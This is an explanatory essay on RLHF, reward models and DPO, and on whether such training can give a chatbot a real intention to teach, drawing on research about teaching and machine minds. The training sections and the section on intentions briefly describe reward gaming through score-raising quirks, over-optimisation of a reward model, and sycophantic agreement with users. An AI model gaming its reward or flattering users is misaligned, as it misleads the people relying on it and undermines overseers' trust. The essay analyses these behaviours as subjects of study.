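# Whether human feedback can give language models an intention to teach, and who the raters are

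## How human feedback trains a language model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model to produce the outputs that people prefer. It relies on the judgement of raters, who read two or more answers to the same request and pick the better one. OpenAI credited the method when it released ChatGPT in 2022, and most chatbot developers have used some form of it since. Many people now ask chatbots to explain things, so it matters whether this training can give a model the aim of making its user learn, or only a teacher's manner.

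Suppose a pupil asks a chatbot to solve 3x + 5 = 20, and a rater has to choose between two answers. One subtracts 5 from both sides, divides by 3 and gives x = 5. The other only asks the pupil what would get rid of the 5. The first answer is complete and easy to check. The second may help the pupil more, or it may irritate a pupil who only wanted to confirm a result, and the rater cannot tell which kind of pupil is asking.

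### From web text to comparisons

Two rounds of training normally come before that choice. In the first, pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gets better at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gives the example of a model that receives the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

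In the next round, imitation, people write good answers to a set of requests, and the developer trains the model to reproduce those answers, again by predicting the next word. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early recipe, used to build OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose methods ChatGPT adopted. The team hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. If people answer equation problems with worked solutions, the model will learn to write worked solutions.

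The next step is to collect preference comparisons. Telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one, so raters can provide more useful feedback per hour by comparing answers. Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers and found that raters, nearly always crowdworkers, usually compare two outputs and mostly can't choose "neither". Without that option, a rater who thinks both answers would teach a pupil badly must still pick one.

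Lambert concludes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives, and all of them may be wrong. Developers also tend to collect preferences only on the last turn of a conversation, so the rater judges the hint before the pupil has replied to it. Some interfaces let raters record how strongly they prefer an answer, for instance on an eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. When several raters have judged the same pair, someone must also choose a rule for combining their verdicts, such as a majority vote.

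### Turning choices into scores

Training calls for far more judgements than people could supply, so the developer trains a second model to predict them. This is the reward model. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a prompt and an answer taken together. The link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

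P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here P is the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B, rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and exp(z) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power z. When the scores are equal, the exponential is 1 and P is one half. As rA increases relative to rB, P approaches 1. P depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to both does not change it, and a score by itself does not measure how good an answer is.

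The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its parameters to make the raters' choices as probable as possible under the model. This means minimising the average of −ln P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer) over all comparisons, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Say that 60 raters in 100 pick the full solution (A) and 40 pick the hint (B). The average loss on this pair is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), which is smallest at P = 0.6. Putting 0.6 into the formula gives exp(−(rA − rB)) = 0.4/0.6, and so

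rA − rB = ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41

The gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, so a 90/10 split would give ln 9, or about 2.2. A 60/40 split would give 0.41 whether all the raters were wavering or two firm camps disagreed. A real reward model rarely has a hundred judgments on one pair of answers. It estimates the gap from patterns across many thousands of prompts, which lets it score answers that no rater has seen.

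### Training against the score

The language model now becomes what reinforcement learning calls a policy: a rule for choosing what to say next. The developer feeds it prompts, lets it write answers, scores them with the reward model and shifts its parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this, with no human labels on them. The goal of the procedure is to find the policy π that maximises

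E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. E is the average over prompts from the training set and the answers that π generates for them. π₀ is the model as it was before this stage. D(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. It is the average, over the answers π generates, of ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), where π(y|x) is the probability that π gives answer y to prompt x. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The positive number β sets how strongly moving away is penalized. Without a restraint like this, a policy can start producing text that scores well for bad reasons. Lambert mentions the repetition of rare word-pieces that happen to raise the score.

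This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model writes the solution and the hint equally often, the earlier score gap of 0.41 with β = 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 in favour of the solution, the same as the split among the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, so the model chooses the solution over the hint about 98% of the time, although only 60% of the raters preferred it.

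The starting model matters just as much. If the vote were reversed, so that 60 raters in 100 favoured the hint, but the starting model wrote 99 solutions for every hint, the ideal policy would still give the hint only about 37 times in 100 at β = 0.1, and fewer than twice in 100 at β = 1. Preference training reweights the probabilities the starting model already gives to each response. Actual training runs only approximate this ideal, but the starting model influences them in the same direction.

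In the standard set-up, one prompt and one answer make up a complete episode, the score applies to the answer as a whole, and the answer has no influence on which prompt comes next. The score therefore doesn't depend on whether the pupil can solve the next equation alone. Developers can build longer episodes, but they have to do so deliberately.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, has the same goal but doesn't need a separate reward model. It rearranges the exact solution for the best policy so that the score r(x, y) equals β · ln(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from another's, so the developer can put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the language model directly on the raters' choices. Each step raises the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's,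 with both measured against the starting model. The method takes little compute and is popular, though Lambert reports that it did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several comparisons. Training can also widen the gap between two answers while making both less likely, in which case probability may shift to answers that nobody compared.

### What else now supplies the signal

Human choices are no longer the only input, and for many developers they are not the main one. The simplest substitute is another language model that compares the responses. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more, and one AI judgement less than a cent. The textbook's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI data are consistent but biased. For example, AI graders tend to favour their own outputs.

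A developer can steer such a grader with written principles. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published in 2022, used a list of them in two ways. A model criticised and rewrote its own answers using a principle, and the developers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model also used principles to choose between answers in pairs, and those choices replaced human comparisons. A rubric is narrower. It lists criteria for one prompt, often with weights, and an AI grader marks each answer against them. A rubric for the equation could reward an answer for leaving the last step to the pupil, or just as easily for stating that x = 5.

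When a program can check the answer, the developer may not need a grader. The program gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This kind of training has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but it is poorly suited to explanation. Lambert contrasts adding up the primes below 20, which has one right answer, with explaining opportunity cost, where someone has to judge the response for clarity and completeness. For the pupil's equation, a program that checks for x = 5 would give the full solution a reward of 1 and the hint a reward of 0.

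Lambert states that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown. Openly documented models vary a good deal. The developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, took the preferred answers from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family, so no rater chose between them. NVIDIA has mixed purchased human preferences with AI feedback for several of its recent models. Lambert concludes that the cheaper alternatives have not fully replaced human data, which companies still regard as a serious competitive advantage. Coyne (2026) goes further in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calling RLHF the dominant technique for aligning pretrained models with human goals.

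People also still write many of the prompts, along with the principles and instructions that AI graders follow. Some human judgement has therefore moved from comparing individual responses to setting the standards for those comparisons.

### Raters, reward and model

The raters' goals, the behavior the reward scores and the trained model's aims can differ, so a model trained on feedback from raters who like good teaching will not necessarily want to teach.

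Raters' preferences depend partly on what they are asked to do. Coyne distinguishes raters who apply the designers' standards on the designers' behalf, raters who supply evidence about some fact, and raters who decide with authority, as representatives of the public. The same rater may choose differently when asked which answer fits company policy, which would leave the pupil understanding more, or which a chatbot ought to give. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their labelers and researchers, and not to human values at large.

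The reward is a number fitted to those choices, and it can diverge from them. In a 2022 Anthropic experiment that Lambert recounts, researchers split a set of preference data in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy against one of the two. After roughly 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. By then, the policy was raising its score through features that the other model, fitted to similar preferences, did not reward.

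The training objective doesn't determine what the trained model aims at. Training changes parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely, and many different internal rules could produce those answers. One model might offer a hint whenever a request looks like homework, while another might work out what the pupil doesn't understand and keep adjusting its help until the pupil can solve the equation alone. Given 3x + 5 = 20, both could write the same hint and receive the same score. They would differ once the pupil replied that the hint made no sense, but a comparison that ends with the hint doesn't include that reply.

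## What counts as an intention to teach

Researchers disagree about what teaching is, and whether a chatbot means to teach when it gives a pupil a hint depends on the definition. Biologists mostly define teaching by what it does for the learner, while many psychologists and philosophers define it by what the teacher is trying to do.

### Teaching without a theory of the learner

The standard definition in biology comes from Caro and Hauser (1992), in *Is there teaching in nonhuman animals?*. An animal A teaches an animal B if three conditions hold:

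- A changes its behaviour only when B, a naive observer, is present.
- A pays some cost for this, or at least gets no immediate benefit.
- As a result, B gains knowledge or a skill sooner, faster or more efficiently than it otherwise would, or learns something it would never have learned.

Without the condition on behaviour, any animal that others copy would count as a teacher. The condition on cost excludes animals that are helping themselves while another watches, and the condition on learning excludes attention from which B learns nothing.

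The best-known case is an ant, *Temnothorax albipennis*. An ant that knows the way to food leads a nestmate there, stopping when the follower stops to take in landmarks. According to Discover Wildlife's *Can animals teach?*, this makes the leader's journey about four times slower than travelling alone. The follower learns the route and can then lead others. This meets all three conditions without requiring the leader to have any idea what its follower knows. Caro and Hauser accepted this consequence, arguing that an animal can teach without being sensitive to its pupil's changing skills or attributing mental states to it, because natural selection could favour guided instruction anyway. According to Strauss (2005), in *Teaching As a Natural Cognitive Ability*, the psychologist David Premack saw a limit here, since a cheetah mother gives no extra lessons to a cub that is slow to learn how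 to kill.

The three conditions can also include cases that aren't teaching. Parents that bring food to their young put themselves at a disadvantage and may teach the young what to eat, but Hoppitt et al. (2008) point out that feeding probably evolved because it keeps the young alive. Qiu and Moll (2022), in *Children's Pedagogical Competence and Child-to-Child Knowledge Transmission*, imagine someone so nervous at another person's arrival that they drop a fragile container and reveal what is inside. The newcomer learns something and the person who dropped the container is worse off, but this isn't teaching. Qiu and Moll conclude that a definition of teaching has to mention intention.

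That conclusion is premature. *How to learn about teaching* (Kline, 2015) explains that biologists use the three conditions as practical signs of behaviour that evolved to help others learn. Dropping containers did not evolve because it helped onlookers learn, so the accident can be ruled out as teaching without appealing to intention. The case shows that the three conditions can misidentify teaching, but it leaves open whether some teaching involves no intention.

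### Closing a gap in someone's knowledge

Pearson, a philosopher of education whom Strauss quotes, held that teaching differs from reciting or acting in a play because the teacher intends to bring about learning. Strauss, building on work by Douglas Frye and Margalit Ziv, defines teaching more fully as acting on beliefs about what a learner knows, with the intention of increasing the learner's understanding. The learner may know nothing about the subject, know part of it or have it wrong.

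An intention to teach requires believing that the pupil doesn't know something and intending to change that. Someone who gives a pupil a hint about solving 3x + 5 = 20 must think the pupil doesn't know how to isolate x, and must give the hint to help them learn how. Someone who gives the same hint to sound clever isn't teaching, even if the pupil learns from it. Teaching in this sense relies on theory of mind, the understanding that other people have beliefs of their own, which may be false.

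The two kinds of definition agree on most behaviour. *The cultural evolution of teaching* (Brandl, Mace and Heyes, 2023) identifies failed teaching as the main case on which they disagree, because a teacher who tries and fails satisfies Strauss's definition but not Caro and Hauser's. Ordinary speech supports both. Qiu and Moll follow the philosopher Gilbert Ryle in treating "teach" as a verb of success, but we can also say that a tutor spent a year teaching French to someone who never learned it. An intention to teach can fail, so pupils' poor test results do not rule out that a chatbot aimed at their learning. Nor do good results establish that it did.

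The choice of definition affects what researchers find. The anthropologist David Lancy counted behaviour as teaching only if people intended it to teach and not to serve some other purpose. He reviewed 1,500 reports and concluded that teaching is rare in hunter-gatherer and other small-scale societies. Hewlett and Roulette used a functional definition. They filmed children aged 12 to 14 months among the Aka, a hunter-gatherer people, and saw about ten teaching events an hour, many of them only seconds long. Pensiero attributes the disagreement in *Why do we teach?* (2026) partly to the definitions and partly to the methods, since ordinary field observation easily misses such brief events.

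Some philosophers think that even Strauss's definition leaves too little for the learner to do. In *How Young Children Learn from Others*, Moll (2020) describes teaching as a joint activity in which teacher and learner each recognise that they are working to extend the learner's knowledge. Moll also follows the philosophers Sebastian Rödl and Will Small in distinguishing teaching from telling, since teaching gives the learner general knowledge that can be applied to new cases. Four-year-olds seem to grasp this distinction. When Moll's team told them facts about animals and asked them to teach a pretend class, most chose general facts, such as "giraffes have black tongues", over what particular giraffes in a picture were doing. By this standard, showing how to undo an addition before a multiplication is teaching, while saying that x = 5 is telling.

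### Born to teach, or taught to

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely's theory of natural pedagogy holds that human infants inherit dispositions that make them receptive to teaching. *Natural Pedagogy and Cultural Pedagogy* (Heyes, 2016) describes the theory's three parts. In ostension, eye contact, prompt responses and baby talk make infants more likely to learn what an adult wants them to learn. In reference, infants look where the adult looks. In relevance, infants are more willing to copy actions whose purpose they can't see than actions they already understand.

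In this theory, teaching works through a communicative intention, which is an intention to change a hearer's mind by having the hearer recognise that intention. A parent who leaves a book about poisonous plants open may hope that the child will learn from it, but one who catches the child's eye, points at a berry and shakes their head also wants the child to see that the warning is for them. According to Scientific American's *Is Pedagogy Specific to Humans?*, Csibra and Gergely claim that natural pedagogy is unique to humans, universal among cultures and a direct product of natural selection.

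Heyes accepts that infants show much of this behaviour but disputes that it evolved for teaching. For example, newborns look longer at faces with a direct gaze, but the direct-gaze pictures in those experiments also had a more face-like arrangement of light and dark. Iguanas, mouse lemurs and chickens also respond to direct gaze. Infants like things that respond to them, but newly hatched bobwhite quail also approach a call that has answered their own distress calls. Heyes suggests that the inherited parts of this behaviour serve social bonding and social learning in general, and that children's experience within a culture adapts them for teaching.

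Brandl and colleagues extend this argument to the teacher. Strauss and Ziv regard teaching as a "natural cognition" because every society has it, other animals lack its intentional form, and children develop it in a regular order without lessons. Brandl and colleagues reply that most of these features cannot settle whether teaching is natural or cultural, since literacy is also complex, specialised, automatic and uniquely human, yet it is a cultural product. The evidence for a regular order comes mainly from industrialised countries, and teaching practices vary a good deal elsewhere. Brandl and colleagues call teaching a "cognitive gadget", which children put together from older abilities by taking part in teaching. Pensiero prefers a third explanation, that teaching is a by-product of the human tendency to cooperate.

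These accounts of where the ability comes from do not change what an intention to teach is. But if Brandl and colleagues are right that an agent can acquire the ability through general-purpose learning, a language model would not be disqualified just because it got its way of teaching from training. Whether such a model can intend anything is a separate question.

### Choosing examples for a learner

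Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, turned one part of teaching, the choice of examples, into a mathematical model. The teacher knows the right idea, or hypothesis, h, and picks an example d according to how strongly it would make the learner believe h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples. At α = 0, the teacher picks at random among true examples, and as α grows, the teacher comes to use only the most convincing ones. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout. The learner, who knows that a teacher chose the example, updates by Bayes' rule:

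P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) · P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) · P(h′)

Here P(h) is the learner's prior belief in h, and the sum is over all the hypotheses h′ the learner is considering. Each equation depends on the other's result, so one way to solve them is to start with a learner who assumes the examples were drawn at random and then repeat the calculation.

Suppose the learner is weighing "even numbers up to 10" against "2, 4 and 8" and thinks them equally likely. A random draw produces 2 with probability 1/5 under "even" and 1/3 under the rival. After seeing 2, the learner's belief in "even" is therefore

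(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/3) = 0.375

The numbers 4 and 8 have the same effect. Seeing 6 or 10 raises the belief to 1, since neither is on the rival list. A teacher of "even" gives the five numbers weights of 0.375, 0.375, 1, 0.375 and 1, which add up to 3.125. The teacher picks 6 with probability 1/3.125 = 0.32, compared with 0.20 for a random draw.

After this single round, a learner who knows about the teacher's habit will treat 2 as weaker evidence for "even", because a teacher of "even" picks it with probability 0.12 instead of 0.20. Belief in "even" after seeing 2 drops to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.33), or about 0.26, which gives the teacher still more reason to avoid 2. If the rounds continue, the probabilities settle. The teacher then picks 6 and 10 with probability 0.40 each, and a learner who sees 2 gives "even" a probability of only 0.17. In effect, the learner reasons that anyone who meant "even"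 would probably have shown 6 or 10.

People behave somewhat like this. Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach the position of a rectangle by marking points inside or outside it. After adjusting for area, they found that 87% of the inside points were in the corners and 97% of the outside points were close to the edge. Other students had to guess a rectangle from marked points. They tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners if they believed a teacher had chosen the points, but not if they had picked the points themselves.

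The teacher's rule has the same form as the ideal policy in preference training. The two are identical if every true example is equally likely at the start, the score is the logarithm of the learner's belief in the truth, and β is 1/α. The same mathematics can therefore describe an agent that pleases raters or one that informs a learner, depending on what the score measures.

The model omits much of what teaching involves. *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, a 2025 article in *Cognitive Science*, found that people learned better from human teachers than from examples that such a model generated. The model's teacher also knows what the learner believes at the start, whereas a real teacher often has to find out. No learner was present in the rectangle experiment. Shafto and colleagues stress that their equations describe the result of the reasoning, which a simpler process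 might also produce. An agent that always shows 6 may have worked out what the learner would infer, or it may just have learned that 6 is a good example.

### Four things to tell apart

The definitions pick out different properties, and an agent can have some without the others.

| Term | Meaning | A case |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching behaviour | Doing what teachers do, such as hinting or asking questions, whatever the cause | An actor playing a tutor |
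| Teaching function | A history of selection or training that favoured the behaviour because it makes others learn | An ant leading a nestmate to food |
| Teaching goal | A disposition to adjust one's behaviour so that the learner ends up knowing or able to do something | A babysitter who keeps changing the explanation until a child can solve one equation |
| Pedagogical intent (an intention to teach) | A teaching goal to which the agent is committed and which guides its choices across situations | A tutor who works for the pupil's understanding in every lesson, even when the pupil would prefer the answer |

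A teaching function depends on the past, while a teaching goal depends on what the agent is now disposed to do. The ant has the function without needing the goal, and the babysitter may have the goal without any relevant history of selection. A chatbot's habit of giving hints has a teaching function only if training favoured it because pupils learned from it. If training favoured the habit because raters liked it, it is only teaching behaviour.

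A textbook contains teaching behaviour, such as questions, hints and worked examples. It may also have a teaching function, if its publisher kept the chapters that readers learned from and replaced the others. But it has no teaching goal, because page 40 is the same whether or not the reader understood page 39. The author had that goal and chose examples for an imagined reader, much as Shafto's students chose points for an absent one. Well-chosen examples are therefore evidence that someone meant to teach, but whatever delivers them need not have that intention.

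A teacher who reads from a script is harder to classify. The script may be excellent and may have a teaching function, but whether the reader has a teaching goal depends on what the reader would do if a pupil looked lost. Observers judge the teaching without seeing that, as Bass, Espinoza and colleagues showed in *Teaching Without Thinking* (2024). They made videos in which a masked teacher gave feedback to three groups of students, either repeating the same remark or making a different one each time. American adults who saw single clips from the repetitive video rated the teaching at 6.26 out of 9 on average. Those who saw the whole video, in which the teacher made the same remark three times, rated it at 4.04.

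In a later experiment, the researchers told viewers that the teacher had repeated the advice because a substitute had given all the groups unclear instructions. Viewers then judged the teacher less automatic and better. Relevance may partly explain this, because identical advice is less likely to suit three different projects, and the explanation gave viewers a reason to think it did. But viewers also judged a teacher more automatic for not checking whether the student was ready to listen, even when the teacher repeated nothing. These results do not fit easily with the sampling model, in which a teacher's quality depends only on the examples chosen.

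Children make similar judgements. Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, showed 178 American children aged three to seven a repetitive teacher and a varied one. When asked who was not really thinking, 73.6% picked the repetitive teacher, and 70.2% said they would rather learn from the varied one. Children with a better theory of mind were more likely to spot the repetitive teacher, even after the researchers controlled for age. A companion task with a virtual toy did not reproduce the usual finding that children concentrate on what a teacher deliberately demonstrates, so the link between these judgements and how children learn remains weak.

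In both studies, people judged teachers they watched on video, and neither study measured whether anyone learned less from a script. The studies show that people read a teacher's state of mind from cues such as repetition, and that the most useful cue is missing from a single remark. A rater who compares two isolated answers is in the same position as the viewers who saw one clip. The cues can also mislead. Adults in the 2024 experiments found a fluent speaker slightly more automatic than a hesitant one, but still rated the fluent speaker the better teacher overall.

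In the last case, a bystander happens to learn from an expert. Pensiero describes a child who watches an adult craft an object. The adult knows that the child might learn something but would be doing the same work anyway. The child learns without any of the four properties being present. A programmer who learns a technique from code that a chatbot wrote on request may be in the same position as the child. The case changes if the adult slows down at the difficult step or turns the object so that the child can see. According to work by Kline that Brandl and colleagues cite, even tolerating a child who gets in the way can count as teaching, provided that the expert is more tolerant when the child stands to learn more.

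### Marks of an intention to teach

Strauss warns that the visible acts of teaching may not reveal the inferences behind them, and the textbook and the script support this. Better evidence is how the help changes when the learner or the situation changes. Brandl and colleagues list the abilities a human teacher uses: spotting errors, following the novice's progress, switching methods, resisting the urge to take over, and representing what the learner knows. Most of the signs an observer could use to recognise an intention to teach follow from that list.

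One sign of an intention to teach is that the teacher tracks what the learner knows. Qiu and Moll describe an experiment in which puppets broke one or two rules of a game. Five-year-olds corrected the particular mistakes each puppet had made, while three- and four-year-olds did not. Younger children tend to take their own effort as proof that the learner has learnt. In Brandl and colleagues' account, a typical answer at three is "I know that he learnt it because I taught him!", while children of four or five more often say that the other child played well. An observer can test whether a teacher tracks the learner's knowledge by keeping the request the same and varying what the learner has shown. For example, a pupil solving 3x + 5 = 20 who writes 3x = 25 has added the 5 instead of subtracting it, and needs different help from one who writes 3x = 15 and stops.

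A teacher also withholds help when that serves learning. The opposite is handover, which means giving the learner the solution instead of helping them find it. Withholding help is evidence of an intention to teach because it usually takes longer and may annoy the learner. But a fixed rule of never giving answers would produce the same behavior, so the observer also needs cases where giving the answer helps. For example, a pupil who has solved an equation and only wants to check the result learns nothing from another hint.

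When an explanation fails, someone who wants the pupil to understand tries another. The teacher might replace the equation with a balance scale, or go back to a simpler problem such as x + 5 = 20. Rewording the first hint, or moving on to follow the lesson plan, is weaker evidence of an intention to teach. Premack's cheetah fails this test because it treats a slow cub the same as the cub's siblings. A branching script can also switch explanations after errors its writers foresaw, so an unexpected error is a more revealing test.

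Together, these signs would be evidence of a teaching goal, but an intention requires the agent to keep that aim across settings. The agent should keep teaching when the subject or pupil changes, when a user presses for the answer, and when no one is grading the lesson. The aim should also take precedence over other aims that the same situation invites. Strauss reports a study in which children aged three and a half and five and a half taught a friend a board game and then played it against the same friend. They cheated when they played but not when they taught. A tutor that gives patient hints whenever a prompt mentions homework, and otherwise does the pupil's work, has at most a teaching goal limited to homework prompts.

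## Whether a language model can have intentions

Looking for signs that a chatbot intends to teach makes sense only if chatbots can have intentions. Philosophers disagree about whether they can. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace this dispute to older disagreements about what language and thought are.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make a detailed case that chatbots lack one kind of intention. They start with a user who asks Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the capital of Spain and learns that it is Madrid. Three claims about such replies are each plausible, but they can't all be true:

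- What chatbots write is meaningful.
- Words are meaningful only if whoever produces them has communicative intentions.
- Chatbots do not have communicative intentions.

The claim that meaning requires intentions comes from the philosopher Paul Grice and his successors. For them, a speaker's intention determines, for example, whether "racket" means a noise or something to play tennis with. Stone and Stojnić reject this claim and keep the other two. They think words get their meaning from the history and conventions of a language. So someone who wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by a slip of the tongue, has said something false, although they never intended to use that word.

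A chatbot's hint about 3x + 5 = 20 can therefore have its ordinary meaning with no intention behind it, so a pupil who understands the hint does not yet have evidence that the chatbot meant to teach. Stone and Stojnić conclude cautiously that chatbots "may well lack" communicative intentions. They give several reasons, and these reasons are what matter for teaching.

### Scores for texts

Stone and Stojnić point out that nothing guarantees a reward model will consistently score texts that convey one proposition above texts that convey another. It might give higher scores to certain words instead. They imagine a user who asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P." A sycophantic chatbot answers "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right, and in both cases the word "yes" earns the score, whatever it conveys.

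But an agent doesn't necessarily aim at the signal used to train it. Developers usually use the reward model only during training, and the finished chatbot answers without it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) discusses an agent that other researchers trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and ran to the end, because it had learned to reach the end of the level rather than to get the coin. Agents trained with the coin in many different places did learn to go for it.

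We can't prove that a model does or doesn't aim to teach just by checking whether its training rewarded pupils' learning. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), explain how training can produce an ability that nobody asked for. A model trained only to predict the next word will do better on a physics textbook if it represents some physics. Similarly, a model might earn high scores partly by working out what would help the user, if raters tend to prefer the resulting answers. Stone and Stojnić's point still gives some reason to doubt that the model aims to teach, because that aim would be a by-product that training might not have produced.

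### Pooled raters and the present pupil

Stone and Stojnić also object that reward models track the combined preferences of crowd workers rather than the current user's attitudes. A pupil who writes 3x = 25 has a false belief about how to undo an addition, but no rater's preference was about that pupil. A high score predicts that raters would like an answer, not that the pupil will understand it. Researchers also dispute whether chatbots respond to people's beliefs at all, since a model could produce suitable replies from shallow cues in the text.

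Training on the pooled judgements of many raters can still produce a model that attends to individual users. Similarly, examiners hold all medical students to the same standards, and the doctors who pass still examine each patient individually. A reward model scores an answer together with the conversation that led to it. If most raters prefer replies that address the user's actual mistake, training favours a model that addresses the mistake of whoever is writing.

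The model's parameters are fixed by the time the pupil writes, but its responses can still change. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this in-context learning, in which a model adapts to examples and corrections within a conversation, is enough for a model to count as changing its mind. Even with pooling, raters don't see whether the pupil learns, so a model could pay close attention to what the pupil writes and still aim at an answer that a rater would approve of.

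### Commitment

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that intending to do something involves committing to it, and that this commitment limits what one considers afterward. This helps anyone with limited time to think. Someone who has decided to take the train stops comparing flights, even though they may miss a cheap one. A tutor who has decided that a pupil should solve for x unaided no longer considers at every turn whether to give the answer.

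Stone and Stojnić contrast this with choosing the action with the highest expected reward. An agent that chooses this way has no reason to keep giving hints if the pupil gets annoyed and giving the solution would now earn more reward. They conclude that it isn't clear whether such choices involve a commitment to any particular outcome.

Ward and colleagues reply that their definition of intention includes commitment, because it applies to an agent's choice of a whole policy, which fixes its later decisions. But having a fixed policy is too weak a test of commitment. A thermostat has one, and so does a tutor that gives hints until the pupil complains and then gives the answer. The tutor's policy would show commitment only if it required the tutor to keep giving hints when something else became tempting.

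A better reply is that developers now build systems that make plans. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes language agents, which combine a language model with files that record beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. The program feeds these records back to the model, which uses them to select its next action. Goldstein and Levinstein add that coding agents often write a list of steps and then follow it. A tutoring agent could likewise record that the pupil should isolate x without help, and read that note before each reply.

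Stone and Stojnić argue that added instructions, retrieved documents and written reasoning may constrain a model's choices, but that the same reward model still guides the selection of its output. Yet a constraint on later choices is much of what Bratman meant by commitment. Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons to doubt that the constraint holds under pressure. Users set an agent's goals, sessions usually begin without memory of earlier ones, and preference training may produce a mix of shallow tendencies with no clear order of priority.

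*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows that some traits can be more stable than others. The researchers filled the start of a conversation with untruthful or harmful answers and then asked new questions. GPT-4 gave harmful answers at about the same rate whatever came before, but it became less truthful as the number of untruthful examples grew. A commitment to teaching would have to be more like the more stable trait, and persist even after a conversation in which the model had repeatedly handed over answers.

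### Full minds and partial ones

Some philosophers think that chatbots have intentions of every kind. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers it. They argue that mental abilities form a network, so a system that really answers questions must also have beliefs, desires and goals.

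They spend much of their case rebutting bad arguments against this view. One goes from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". A van Gogh painting is pigment suspended in oil, but nobody concludes that it is just that. Another treats odd mistakes as proof that there is no mind. Children make things up and give irrelevant answers, and we don't doubt that they have thoughts.

Stone and Stojnić avoid both mistakes because they start from what communicative intentions require. They complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what such an intention would be for ChatGPT. How natural a description sounds is also a poor guide to whether something is teaching. "ChatGPT is teaching the pupil" sounds as natural as "ChatGPT understood the question", but people would also say that an actor playing a tutor is teaching the pupil.

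Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against existing theories of the mind, beginning with five conditions that philosophers have proposed for mental representation. To count as representations, internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from some process of selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models satisfy all five.

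Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without telling it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained a second program, called a probe, to work out the board position from the model's internal activity. The probe identified whether squares were black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The model did equally well in games with an opening move that the researchers had left out of its training, which is hard to explain as memorisation.

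A language model can represent a game board without wanting to win. To have beliefs and desires, a system also needs stable dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have them. They think instability may be the most serious threat to the claim that they do, because a small change in the wording of a request can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. They suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent with its own goals, or that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain the varied behaviour.

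Neither possibility is enough for an intention to teach. If each conversation creates a new agent, a chatbot could aim to teach one pupil but not the next. If its stable goal is to please, the chatbot will teach pupils who enjoy being taught and do the homework for those who don't.

### Meaningless words and borrowed ones

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, agree with Stone and Stojnić that chatbots lack the relevant intentions but keep the claim that meaning requires them. They conclude that what chatbots write has no literal meaning. Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", meaning the animal, but the object in the window is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false, even if everyone else can see what is stuck there. They take this to show that the speaker's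 intention determines which sense "bat" has in the sentence. If a chatbot without intentions produced the same sentence, nothing would determine which sense the word had.

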